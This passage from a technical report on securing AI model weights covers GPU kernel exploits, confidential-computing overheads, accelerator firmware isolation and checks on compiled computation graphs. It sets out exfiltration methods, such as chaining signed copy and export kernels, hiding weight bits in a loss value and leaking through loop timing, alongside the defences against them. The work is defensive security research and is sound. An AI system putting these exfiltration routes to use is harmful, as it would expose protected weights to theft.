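Bugs matter in the trusted kernels, which have access to the weights. A hostile author doesn't need a bug in their own kernel, because they can write any instructions they like there. If a research script can send a trusted kernel a malformed input that makes it write past a buffer, the script may be able to take control of that kernel. Yanan Guo, Zhenkai Zhang and Jun Yang demonstrated such attacks on CUDA programs in 2024, injecting code and changing functions' return addresses. The kernel's signature would still be valid, because it covers the code and not the input.

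*WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a defence that checks returns and indirect calls (jumps to an address that the kernel reads from memory or a register) just before the GPU executes them, and stops any whose target isn't on a list recovered from the binary. It blocked the test attacks at every point it covered, but some indirect calls had no recoverable list, and 45 lists contained more than one target, so an attacker could still swap one permitted function for another. The version that covers the most code adds 800 to 930% to the running time because it calls a checking function from inside the kernel. Faster versions exist only for small sets of reviewed code on one type of GPU.

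Avoiding instructions that an attacker could redirect would add less overhead. Of the 125 GPU binaries that Santos-Grueiro classified, 86 had no returns or indirect jumps, partly because compilers often copy small functions into the code that calls them. A lab could ban both from its trusted kernels. It could also ban them from research kernels, since a kernel that can jump to an arbitrary instruction could skip Guardian's checks.

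Another attack leaves the control flow intact, so the kernel runs exactly the instructions its author intended. GPUs run threads in groups called warps, and CUDA lets a warp take a vote, for example on whether every thread found its record valid. In *Gerrymandering the Warp*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) corrupts the data that determines which threads count in the vote. If the one thread that found a bad record is left out, the vote passes. The corrupted data changed the decision in all 102 main test cases. Versions that recomputed the membership from trusted values, or checked it against them, gave the right answer in all 102.

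If a trusted kernel checks its inputs by vote, a research script that supplies both the data and the list of voting threads could get a bad request accepted. The weight process should therefore work out the list itself. Guardian's address checks don't have this weakness, because each thread confines its own addresses.

### Kernels that have to use the weights

None of these defences helps when a kernel needs the weights for its calculation. Suppose a researcher's kernel has to multiply activations by a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The lab must let it read the matrix and write to an output buffer. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up about 34 MB, and the output for 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens takes up about 34 GB, 1,000 times as much. The kernel could copy the weights into that buffer while keeping every load and store within bounds. Address checks would not catch this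 because they don't examine the values being written.

Bounds checks are therefore useful only for kernels that never need the weights. An attention kernel can be one of them if the lab splits the attention layer into two steps. Signed kernels can first multiply the layer's input by weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values. The researcher's kernel can then compare the queries with the keys and combine the values, which requires no weights.

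| Kernel | Needs weights or their gradients? |
|---|---|
| Attention over finished queries, keys and values | No |
| Activation functions, softmax, dropout | No |
| Position encoding by rotation | No |
| Compressing the cache used in inference | No |
| Loss functions and token sampling | No |
| Normalization | Only to apply a learned scale, which a signed kernel can do |
| Embedding lookup | Yes |
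| Matrix multiplication, including quantized and sparse forms | Yes |
| Several steps fused into one kernel with a multiplication | Yes |
| Optimizer updates and gradient compression | Yes |

By this rough sorting, about half the kinds of kernel in a language model can run without the weights. The share is probably somewhat higher among kernels that researchers write by hand, because they can usually take matrix multiplication from a library. In the neural networks that Mai and colleagues tested, all the kernels came from libraries or PyTorch's code generation, and matrix multiplication accounted for more than 70% of the instructions. The share of kernels that can run without the weights would be lower in a team that works on optimizers or number formats, where nearly every new kernel has to use them. The lab still has to sign the kernels that use the weights, or check their arithmetic.

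A research kernel without access to the weights can still compute information about them. In training, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. A kernel that received both could calculate the weight gradient, which needs the same protection as the weights, so the weight process shouldn't supply both from the same layer.

Splitting the attention layer also takes time. For eight sequences of 4,096 tokens with 8,192 numbers per token, the queries, keys and values come to 1.6 GB, and the result adds 0.5 GB. Honeycomb copied data between two programs on the GPU at up to 233 GB per second. At that speed, copying all of this once would take about 9 milliseconds per layer, or 0.7 seconds for the forward pass of an 80-layer model. The weight process can avoid most of this by writing the queries, keys and values straight into memory that the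 research kernel can read but not change. The lab would still lose the speedup from fusing the multiplications and the attention step into one kernel.

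## Keeping the host and unsigned code out of the accelerator

A kernel that multiplies by the weights has to run on the accelerator that holds them, so the lab has to review and sign it. But on an ordinary GPU server, software on the host would check the signature. An attacker who gains root access to the host can skip the check or make the driver copy the weights out of GPU memory.

A stronger design treats the whole host as hostile, including its operating system, its driver and its Python processes. The weights reach the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only in its own memory and encrypts everything it sends back. The host still stores files and starts jobs, but it handles only ciphertext.

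### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered part of this design since the H100. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes protections on both the CPU and the GPU. On the CPU, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. On the GPU, a confidential mode keeps the host out of the GPU's memory. The GPU driver runs inside the protected virtual machine.

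Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain how the CPU and GPU sides connect. The first step is attestation, in which hardware proves what software it is running. The CPU signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU signs its own report. Both signatures trace back to the manufacturers' keys, so a remote party can check them. The GPU releases the session keys for its encrypted link only after this check succeeds.

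The driver encrypts data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering, and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way. Commands to launch kernels travel over an encrypted channel to the GPU's control processor, and linked GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic.

The key that decrypts the weights is separate from these session keys. A lab could use a key server, like the one in Anthropic's inference design, that sends the weight key only after checking the reports from both the CPU and the GPU. Lee and colleagues treat plaintext weights in GPU memory as safe because that memory is inside the GPU's package.

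The weak point is the virtual machine on the CPU. The trusted computing base includes its kernel, the driver, the CUDA libraries, and any other program in the virtual machine that can reach the GPU or the driver's memory. The weights also usually pass through the virtual machine in plaintext. Lee and colleagues cite a proposal to avoid this step by letting the sender share a key directly with the GPU.

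A malicious package is therefore as dangerous in this machine as in an ordinary one. Attestation doesn't help, because it covers only the software present at launch, not packages that a script downloads later. Research code therefore has to stay outside the machine.

### Ascend-CC: trusting only the chip

Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich removed the CPU from the trusted computing base altogether. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator for neural networks. The host runs PyTorch and the driver as usual, and the system works as follows:

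1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and every operator binary, the compiled program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication. The owner also computes an authentication code, a checksum that only a key holder can produce, over the binaries in their intended order.
2. The host copies the encrypted files to the chip and queues a list of tasks, each pointing to a binary.
3. When the host asks the chip to run the model, the firmware first removes the host's access to the weights, the inputs, the working memory and the task queue.
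4. The firmware checks the address of each task's binary, the binaries themselves and their order. If anything differs from what the owners of the model and the data approved, it stops.
5. It decrypts the weights and runs the tasks.
6. It encrypts the output, and only then lets the host read that part of memory. It also overwrites the old input with zeros before the host can use that memory again.

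The chip starts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and the firmware blocks debugging commands, which could otherwise read memory directly.

Dhar and colleagues tested inference on Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and on GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. The Llama models generally took less than 0.1% longer. GPT-Neo took 0.91% longer on inputs of about 2,000 tokens and 16% longer on inputs of 50 tokens, because encryption takes up a larger share of a very short computation. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71% longer, but the normal load took only about a quarter of a second.

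The tests ran one request at a time and didn't include training. The scheme also needs the full list of tasks before the computation starts. That suits a finished model better than PyTorch's usual approach of sending each operation as the script reaches it.

The check may also be incomplete. It authenticates the programs and their start addresses, but Dhar and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the addresses of the tensors that each program reads and writes. If the host can change those tensor addresses, an approved copying program could copy the wrong tensor.

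### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft would require the accelerator to protect itself, as the Ascend prototype does. The two most relevant controls use labels from NIST's catalogue. Under SC-49, the accelerator's hardware must keep the host out of any memory that holds sensitive data. The accelerator sets the access rules, and a superuser on the host can't override them. Under SI-7(15), the accelerator must check a signature on all the code it runs, including each operator binary.

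Other controls support these two. The accelerator must revoke the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting before it restores that access. It must keep its keys where the host can't reach them, and linked accelerators must authenticate each other without relying on the host. Thiergart and colleagues also tell labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware.

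Current NVIDIA hardware doesn't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, depends on the protected virtual machine for both memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Changing the hardware takes years, so the draft urges labs to approach chip makers while the next designs can still be changed.

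### A permitted copy and a permitted export

Signing operations individually leaves room for composition attacks. Suppose a lab has signed two kernels for its inference servers. The first copies a tensor within accelerator memory, which the servers need to do to manage the cache. The second encrypts the results buffer and passes it to the host so users can receive their answers. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, because the first never sends data out of the accelerator and the second never accesses the weights.

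An attacker who controls the host then uses the copy kernel to move a weight matrix into the results buffer and the export kernel to send the buffer out, with every signature still valid. If the attacker has also logged in as an ordinary user, the accelerator encrypts the weights with a key that the attacker holds.

The first of the draft's two possible remedies is for firmware to accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC. The copy and the export would still be allowed, but only at the points where the approved job uses them. The approval would have to cover the tensor addresses as well as the order, or the attacker could keep the sequence and change what the copy kernel copies.

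The second remedy is to restrict jobs to fused kernels, each of which is a single program that performs many operations. The host can start the program but can't insert anything between its steps. A fused kernel might run the whole model and write out only the next token. Thiergart and colleagues note that this approach doesn't require the chip maker's help but may be more complicated for the lab, which has to verify that no fused kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with the others.

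The draft leaves open how feasible both remedies are for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Inference looks easiest, because the same operations repeat for every token. Interpretability looks hardest, because each experiment may read out a different intermediate result and so need its own sequence or fused kernel.

### The cost on one GPU

Confidential mode slows kernel launches and traffic between linked GPUs, as well as the copies between CPU and GPU that Zhu and colleagues identified as the bottleneck. The overhead therefore depends on how often a job launches kernels and transfers data.

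In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) served two language models on a rented H100. With confidential mode on, the first token took 22% longer to arrive from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Total throughput fell by 15% and 17%. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed instead of the speed with confidential mode off.

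The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They didn't measure which component caused the slowdown, and they ran without Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of start-up software.

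Asad and Grunseid found much lower overheads on the newer B200, but only after they changed the software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that may benefit from low figures, but they also published the high ones. Each test compared the same job on the same server with confidential mode on and off.

Asad and Grunseid found that each kernel launch took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. A two-second training step with 5,000 launches would lose about 61 milliseconds, or 3%, if none of the delay overlapped with computation. A CUDA graph, a recorded list of launches that the program replays with one command, reduces this delay. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program launched the kernels separately, and 1.04 times as long with a graph. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to the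 launches, but 181 launches at an extra 12 microseconds each account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added.

Reading results back can slow inference more than launching kernels does. SGLang, a widely used inference server, normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, and Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% of its throughput. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model ran within 1% of its normal speed at up to 32 simultaneous requests, and its largest slowdown across ten combinations of input and output length was 6.5%. Fixed delays are a smaller share of a larger model's running time, so a patched 8B model might not do quite as well.

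Bulk copies stayed slow regardless of the software. One CPU core did the encryption for each GPU, which limited copies to about 10 GB per second, and adding threads didn't help.

### Linked GPUs and training

On four linked B200s, NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11 to 18%, and small writes to another GPU took about four times as long. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, but their measurements imply 16% for adding up values across GPUs (156 GB per second instead of 185) and 13% for exchanging them.

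Most inference jobs lose less than this because they spend only part of their time on communication. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four when generating 2,048-token answers. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, and this exchange takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

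Training requires more communication. On eight GPUs, a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A model of about 43 billion parameters that activates only some of its parts for each token took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid put the training overhead at 10 to 13%, but this leaves out their test of the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit arithmetic, which took 24% longer.

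Lee and colleagues reported far worse results in 2025 for data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs average their gradients. On four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. But NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for this set-up, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs to run on the GPUs. The B200 figures are better evidence for current NVIDIA hardware because they measure the encryption that NVIDIA ships.

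The 2025 study does explain why many small transfers are slow. With n GPUs and k rounds of averaging per step, each GPU performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption or decryption operations, each with an integrity check. GPT-2 XL needed 142 rounds, so four GPUs meant 1,704 operations per GPU in every step. When Lee and colleagues combined the gradients into bundles about ten times as large, the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to about 3.

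| Test | GPUs | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: serving 7B and 30B models | 1 H100 | 15% and 17% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid: serving an 8B model, standard software | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid: serving a 72B model, changed software | 1 B200 | Under 1% at most loads; 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid: serving a 229B model, long answers | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% or about 3% less output |
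| Asad and Grunseid: the same model, short answers | 8 B200s | 14% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid: training a 41B model, 16-bit or 8-bit | 8 B200s | Steps 13% or 24% longer |
| Lee and colleagues: training GPT-2 XL, emulated encryption | 4 | 41.6 times as long; about 3 times after tuning |

None of these tests covers training across several machines. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. If each GPU had to send 40 GB of gradients to another machine every step, encrypting them at 10 GB per second would take four seconds.

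### Changing a signed kernel every day

Under the SL5 draft, a researcher who edits a kernel can't rerun it on the real weights until the lab has tested and signed the new version. Changing a single constant produces a new binary, which needs a new signature. If testing and signing take two hours, a researcher who used to try ten versions in an eight-hour day can try four.

Automatic validators such as Honeycomb can shorten the wait for kernels that don't touch the weights. For kernels that do, the reviewer also has to consider combinations with the kernels already approved. A library of 200 signed kernels has 40,000 ordered pairs, counting a kernel followed by itself, and adding one more kernel creates 401 new pairs. Longer chains are far more numerous, so nobody can review them all by hand.

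Approved sequences and fused kernels remove most of these combinations but make each change more work. With sequences, a lab that replaces a kernel must also update the approved record of every job that uses it. With fused kernels, the lab must rebuild and verify the whole program. A lab can sign a kernel with adjustable settings so that researchers can vary a block size or a threshold without a new signature, but an attacker on the host can then choose those values too.

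NVIDIA's confidential mode also makes it harder to tune a kernel for speed. Asad and Grunseid report that it deliberately disables kernel profiling and restricts fine-grained timers, because both could leak information. One CUDA timing function can return negative times. The researcher therefore has to tune outside confidential mode, where different methods may be fastest. For example, some of NVIDIA's fast kernels send data to several linked GPUs at once, a method that confidential mode blocks.

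### Detecting altered kernels at run time

Signatures don't stop an attacker from corrupting a trusted GPU kernel while it runs. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect these attacks from the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as instructions executed and memory reads.

ShadowScope first records the counters during trusted runs. It adds a small marker function before and after each kernel, and the marker's unusual memory operation stands out in the readings. The markers divide a program into segments, and ShadowScope compares each segment with its trusted recording. Comparing by segment makes the check less sensitive to ordinary variation in how a GPU schedules its threads. If a segment differs too much, ShadowScope flags the run and stops it.

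Almusaddar and colleagues tested the ShadowScope software on two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. They used four kinds of attack: buffer overflows, a published attack that takes control of a kernel, Rowhammer (which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells), and attempts to slow other programs down. Under controlled conditions, ShadowScope detected up to 100% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as 0%. These are best-case results, and a training run with millions of kernel launches would need a false-alarm rate very close to zero.

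The software version's counters update too slowly to show what happens inside short kernels, and reading them adds a lot of overhead. Attackers can also use performance counters to spy on other programs, so operators often disable them. ShadowScope reads the counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, and confidential mode disables at least CUPTI's tracing, so ShadowScope probably doesn't work in that mode. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore propose a hardware version, ShadowScope+, which has an average overhead of 4.6% but isn't included in any GPU on the market.

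Both versions assume that the attacker is an unprivileged remote user who works entirely on the GPU and can't tamper with the counters. A hostile host doesn't fit that assumption, and it wouldn't need to alter a kernel anyway, because a signed copy kernel executes the same instructions and makes the same number of reads and writes whether it moves 34 MB of weights or 34 MB of activations.

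## Compiled computation graphs as the interface to the weights

A reviewer must check every change to an approved sequence or fused kernel, and researchers change their programs throughout the day. A computation graph, which describes tensor operations and the order in which they run, could let the lab check each new program automatically. The research code runs in a sandbox that contains the shape of every weight matrix but none of the values. It builds a graph and sends it to the weight process, which checks the graph, compiles it into machine code, runs it on the real weights and returns only the results that the lab permits.

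One graph can describe a whole training step, so the script makes few calls across the boundary. The lab also doesn't have to foresee every request, because something like a new optimizer is just more additions and multiplications in the graph.

### From a Python function to a graph

JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, builds graphs by tracing. When a researcher marks a function for compilation, JAX calls it with placeholders that have a shape and a number type but no data. Each time the function multiplies or adds placeholders, JAX records the operation, works out the shape of the result and returns a new placeholder. Ordinary Python, such as a loop that builds 80 layers, runs during tracing and leaves only its tensor operations in the graph. Tracing doesn't require the weights, so it can happen in the sandbox.

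JAX then writes the operations in a standard format called StableHLO. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* describes it as a layer between frameworks, such as JAX and PyTorch, and compilers, such as XLA, which produces code for GPUs and for Google's TPU accelerators. Suppose a researcher wants the mean squared error of one linear layer on eight examples, each with four inputs and three outputs. In simplified notation, the graph is:

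```
W    : 4x3 numbers     (weights)
x    : 8x4 numbers     (inputs)
t    : 8x3 numbers     (correct answers)

y    = dot_general(x, W)     8x3
d    = subtract(y, t)        8x3
s    = multiply(d, d)        8x3
sum  = reduce_add(s)         one number
loss = divide(sum, 24)       one number

return loss
```

`dot_general` is a matrix multiplication, and 24 is the number of squared errors in the average. The sandbox supplies `x` and `t`, while `W` is only a name and a shape until the weight process fills in its values.

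The graph contains no memory addresses. XLA decides where each tensor goes when it compiles the program, so a researcher can't add an offset to a pointer and read a neighboring tensor, as they could in a hand-written GPU kernel. The reordering kernel that Honeycomb's validator rejected is not a problem here, because in StableHLO it is a gather operation, which clamps out-of-range indices to the valid range.

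*Evaluating Cross-Architecture Performance Modeling of Distributed ML Workloads Using StableHLO* (Svedas, Laubeuf et al., 2026) uses StableHLO graphs to predict how fast training would run on machines the researchers didn't have. They chose this format partly because it has a fixed, versioned set of operations and can represent a full training step, including the optimizer update and the communication between accelerators. A fixed set of operations also suits a security check, because the lab can write a rule for each one.

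PyTorch's torch.export function traces a model with "fake" tensors, which have shapes but no data, and produces a graph in which the weights are named inputs. Another tool can translate this graph into StableHLO. torch.compile is less suitable because it returns to ordinary Python wherever it meets code it can't trace, and that Python would need the tensors' real values. The main use of torch.export is inference, and support for exporting a full training step was still in development in spring 2026. Until that support is ready, the weight process could accept a graph of the forward pass and derive the gradients itself, but this would enlarge the trusted computing base.

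### What the checker should refuse

Such a graph is easy to parse. *SCALE-Sim TPU* (2026) describes a hardware simulator that reads StableHLO and records each operation's type, tensor shapes and number format. A checker would start with the same information, recompute the shape of every result, and apply a rule to each operation.

| In the graph | Rule |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, reshaping, reductions, gathers | Allow |
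| Communication between accelerators | Allow if all of them belong to the weight process |
| Callbacks to Python on the host | Refuse |
| Custom calls to outside binaries | Refuse unless the lab has approved the exact code |
| Transfers to the host during the run; file and network operations | Refuse |
| Loops whose length depends on data | Require a fixed number of iterations |
| Results as large as a parameter | Keep inside the boundary; approve each export individually |

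Callbacks let a compiled JAX program call a Python function while it runs, usually to print an intermediate value. Running that function in the weight process would put research code back beside the weights, while running it in the sandbox would expose the values it receives to the sandbox.

A custom call passes tensors to a function that the compiler didn't produce. OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* shows that the graph identifies the function by name and that the function receives a pointer to each tensor's memory. The function can then do anything that native code in that process can do. Approving functions by name isn't always enough. For a kernel written in Pallas, JAX's language for custom kernels, the graph contains a call to a generic function and carries the kernel's code as an attribute of that call. If the checker approved the generic name, it would approve every Pallas kernel.

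StableHLO has no operation for opening a file, but it can exchange data with the host during a run. TensorFlow's own graph format also has operations that read and write files. In either format, data should enter only through declared inputs and leave only through declared outputs. TensorFlow's *hlo ops*, the reference for a close relative of StableHLO, gives each operation's memory effects, and a lab could start its list of permitted operations with those that have none. TensorFlow's developers wrote these labels to help compilers optimize, so a security reviewer would have to confirm them.

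The rule for large results must allow exceptions, because a training step returns updated weights the same size as the old ones. The weight process should keep the updated weights and give the script a handle that it can pass to the next graph but can't use to read the weights.

### A valid graph that returns the weights

If the last line of the example is changed to "return W", the compiler will still accept the graph, because it declares W as a 4-by-3 matrix and returns a 4-by-3 matrix. A type check only verifies that the operations fit together, not whether the result is secret.

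A limit on the size of results would catch this graph, but it would miss one that returns a single element of W under the name "loss", because a real loss is also one number. A subtler graph could calculate the real loss and hide part of a weight in its last few digits, and the training curve would look normal. Allowing only averages doesn't help either, because the average of 24 copies of a weight is that weight.

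The checker could instead mark W and everything calculated from it as secret. In the honest graph, this marks y, d, s, the sum and the loss, so marking doesn't distinguish the honest result from the stolen one. It does identify results that don't depend on the weights, such as statistics about the training data, and these can leave freely. Everything else needs a cap on the total information that leaves.

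The marks also have to persist across graphs. Otherwise one graph could copy W into a tensor that the script calls "activations", and a second graph could export that tensor. This is the composition attack with graphs in place of kernels. The weight process can prevent it by storing each tensor's mark with its handle, where the script can't change the mark.

### Chiron: untrusted model design, trusted training

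*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) divides the work in much this way, although, like Citadel++, it was built to protect training data. It lets a cloud service train models on its customers' data without seeing the data or revealing its model design. Both sides put their material into an enclave, an area of memory that Intel's SGX hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

Inside the enclave, the service's design code runs in a sandbox called Ryoan. The code can examine the data and choose a model, but once it has the data it can't use the network or the disk. It describes the model as a graph in Theano, an early Python framework, and passes the graph to build_model. A trusted copy of Theano outside the sandbox turns the graph into C code and compiles it. The design code then calls train_model once for each batch of data. It can also call examine_model to get the loss or gradients,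 which help it decide when to stop training.

That last call is safe in Chiron because the design code can't directly send what it learns to anyone. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that it could still leak dozens of bits, for example through the number of training iterations. A script that experiments on an AI lab's weights has to return results to its author, so a lab that copied the design would have to keep the gradients from the script.

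The tests used only processors, because GPUs had no enclaves at the time, and Hunt and colleagues partly estimated the timings because the version of SGX they needed wasn't yet available. Training a small image model with 2.3 million parameters took 4 to 20% longer than with unmodified Theano. For a larger model, the text reports a 16% slowdown, but the accompanying table shows Chiron finishing slightly sooner, in 38.85 hours instead of 39.83. Hunt and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to SGX, which slows access to memory, rather than to the sandbox. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a graph interface would slow down work on an accelerator.

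### Pathways and JAX's proxy

Google's Pathways is better evidence on speed. In ordinary JAX, every machine with accelerators runs its own copy of the researcher's Python program. In Pathways, a single Python program, the client, controls all the accelerators over the network. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which the client sends compiled functions to remote servers and holds only opaque handles to the data there. A researcher can also trace a block of code that calls several compiled functions, and Pathways submits them all as one program.

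Barham and colleagues found that the remote client matches the speed of ordinary JAX when a computation lasts at least 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs, or 35 milliseconds on 2,048 TPUs. A two-second training step is far above both thresholds. Pathways and JAX also processed the same number of tokens per second when training T5 language models with 270 million to 11 billion parameters.

Work on the host machines, such as scheduling and communicating with the controller, takes up a larger share of the time when computations are very short. *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs* (Chen, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, receives rewards for them and then trains on the result. On 128 chips, host work took up 36% of each step for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 8% at 32 billion and 1.4% at 405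 billion. Some of that work would exist without a central controller, so these shares overstate the time the controller adds.

The Meta team then built an alternative with a controller on every host. On short mathematics problems with 64 chips, the smallest model took 6.75 seconds per step under Pathways and 2.03 under the alternative. Nearly half of the difference came from generating tokens, which took 2.15 milliseconds per round under Pathways and 0.90 under the alternative. Pathways also spent about a second per step admitting 2,048 requests one at a time. A 32-billion-parameter model still took 1.58 times as long under Pathways on the same task. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because Pathways is closed source and Chen, Rehm and colleagues couldn't tune it as thoroughly as their own system.

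The Meta design puts the Python controller on the same hosts as the weights, which a secure system must avoid. But a lab could recover much of the speed by writing one signed program that generates tokens inside the weight process. The research code would send the prompts in a single request and collect the answers, instead of issuing a command for every token.

Google sells Pathways to cloud customers. The researcher's JAX program, the client, connects to a proxy server, which forwards its operations to the rest of the system. Only the workers need accelerators. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud* says that the company uses Pathways to train Gemini, so this arrangement works for very large training runs. According to Google Cloud's *Port JAX workloads to Pathways*, the researcher switches to the proxy by setting one environment variable, and the workers can save checkpoints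 to storage without sending them through the client.

Google designed this split for convenience and scale, and several features would undo it as a security boundary:

- The client can fetch any tensor for which it holds a handle. The proxy server would be the natural place for the checker and for the limits on results.
- An optional "sidecar" runs the user's Python on the accelerator machines. Google Cloud strongly recommends this for loading data at scale, because a single remote machine becomes a bottleneck. A lab could instead run the data loaders on several machines without weights. Batches of text are small enough to send over the network.
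- Pathways stores compiled programs in a shared storage bucket so that it doesn't have to compile them again. Anyone who can write to the bucket could replace a program after the checker has approved its graph. The weight process would need to verify a signature on each program it loads.

### Declaring graphs to a chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes computation graphs for a different reason. It describes hardware that would let an AI developer prove facts about its use of computing power, such as the total number of operations in a training run, without revealing the model. A separate processor attached to each accelerator would check the developer's claims.

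The developer could declare the whole graph in advance or declare each operation as it happens. The processor could check an advance declaration before the run and then confirm that the accelerator follows it. With step-by-step declarations, it would check the log periodically, which is adequate for counting operations because a regulator can act on the total later. Only the advance declaration is useful to a lab protecting its weights, because the weights may already have leaked by the time a periodic check runs.

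Storing the logs could also be harder than Petrie and Aarne suggest. They assume ten kernels per second on each accelerator and one kilobyte per kernel, or 1 GB per second for 100,000 accelerators. A training step with 5,000 kernel launches in two seconds would produce log data 250 times as fast. A graph declared in advance avoids this, because the processor can store it once and count repetitions.

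Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to write the declarations. Developers could describe each operation in general-purpose code, which would require care with security, or choose from a library of predefined operations, similar to StableHLO's fixed set. Petrie and Aarne also warn that some questions about what a general program will do cannot be answered automatically, a result known as Rice's theorem. A StableHLO graph with a fixed number of loop iterations avoids most of this difficulty because the checker can follow every operation to the end.

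### Programs that depend on their data

Tracing records one path through the code. If a function contains a Python "if" that depends on a tensor's value, JAX raises an error, because the tensor's placeholder has no value during tracing. The researcher has to write the choice as an operation in the graph. StableHLO has conditionals and loops for this, and in simple cases the graph can calculate both branches and select one.

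Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few parts of the network, are the usual example of a program whose computation depends on its data. Petrie and Aarne say that a standard static graph can't describe this routing in advance. But developers have trained such models with XLA by giving each part of the network a fixed number of places for tokens, which turns the routing into a gather operation with a known shape. The accelerator wastes work on places that stay empty, and the model may lose a little accuracy when tokens don't fit.

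Loops that stop when some value is reached can also leak weights. If a graph can loop until a counter equals a number taken from a weight, the running time reveals that number. Requiring a fixed number of iterations prevents this leak but makes every run as long as the longest one. A lab could allow variable lengths for ordinary text generation, where a signed loop determines when to stop, and forbid them in graphs that researchers write.

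### Custom kernels, debugging and compile time

Many of the fastest programs depend on hand-written kernels, which the checker would reject as custom calls. But MaxText, Google's open-source code for training language models, uses custom kernels only for the most complex, performance-sensitive parts and leaves the rest to XLA, while other high-performance frameworks rely on them heavily, according to MaxText's *Architecture overview*. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* lists a curated kernel library called Tokamax, and a lab could review and sign such a library once. This would help less if a team's research consists of inventing new kernels, because each one would still need to be signed or validated.

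Tracing in the sandbox catches mistakes in tensor shapes without any weights, which makes debugging easier. The researcher can also compile the same graph in the sandbox, run it on a small model with random weights, and print any value. Google Cloud's *Run an interactive workload with Pathways* explains how to connect a running cluster to a program outside it, such as a notebook. In a secure version, the notebook would stay outside the enclave and send graphs in, which would comply with the SL5 draft's ban on notebooks inside.

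Errors that appear only with the trained weights are harder to find. If the loss becomes infinite at step 40,000, a researcher would normally print the activations layer by layer. With a compiled graph, the researcher would have to add a few permitted outputs, such as the largest activation in each layer, and recompile it.

Compilation delays every change to the graph. *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for accelerated Quantum-Inspired Homogenization* (2025), a comparison of processors for physics simulations, found that JAX's warm-up phase can take up most of the running time of short programs and cancel the benefit of using JAX, although later runs can skip it. If compiling a large model's graph took three minutes, a researcher who tested forty variants in a day would wait two hours. If the variants differ only in numbers, such as a learning rate or the direction of a probe, the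 script can pass these as inputs and compile the graph once.

Large language models repeat the same block of operations many times, so a compiler can reuse its work. When Svedas and colleagues stored the result for each distinct part of a graph instead of compiling and timing it again, their measurements took 89.7% less time for Llama 3 models but only 26.8% less for ResNet image models, which have less repetition. Teams that use JAX already accept compile times, so the delay would be new mainly for researchers who run PyTorch one operation at a time.

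### The compiler as a target

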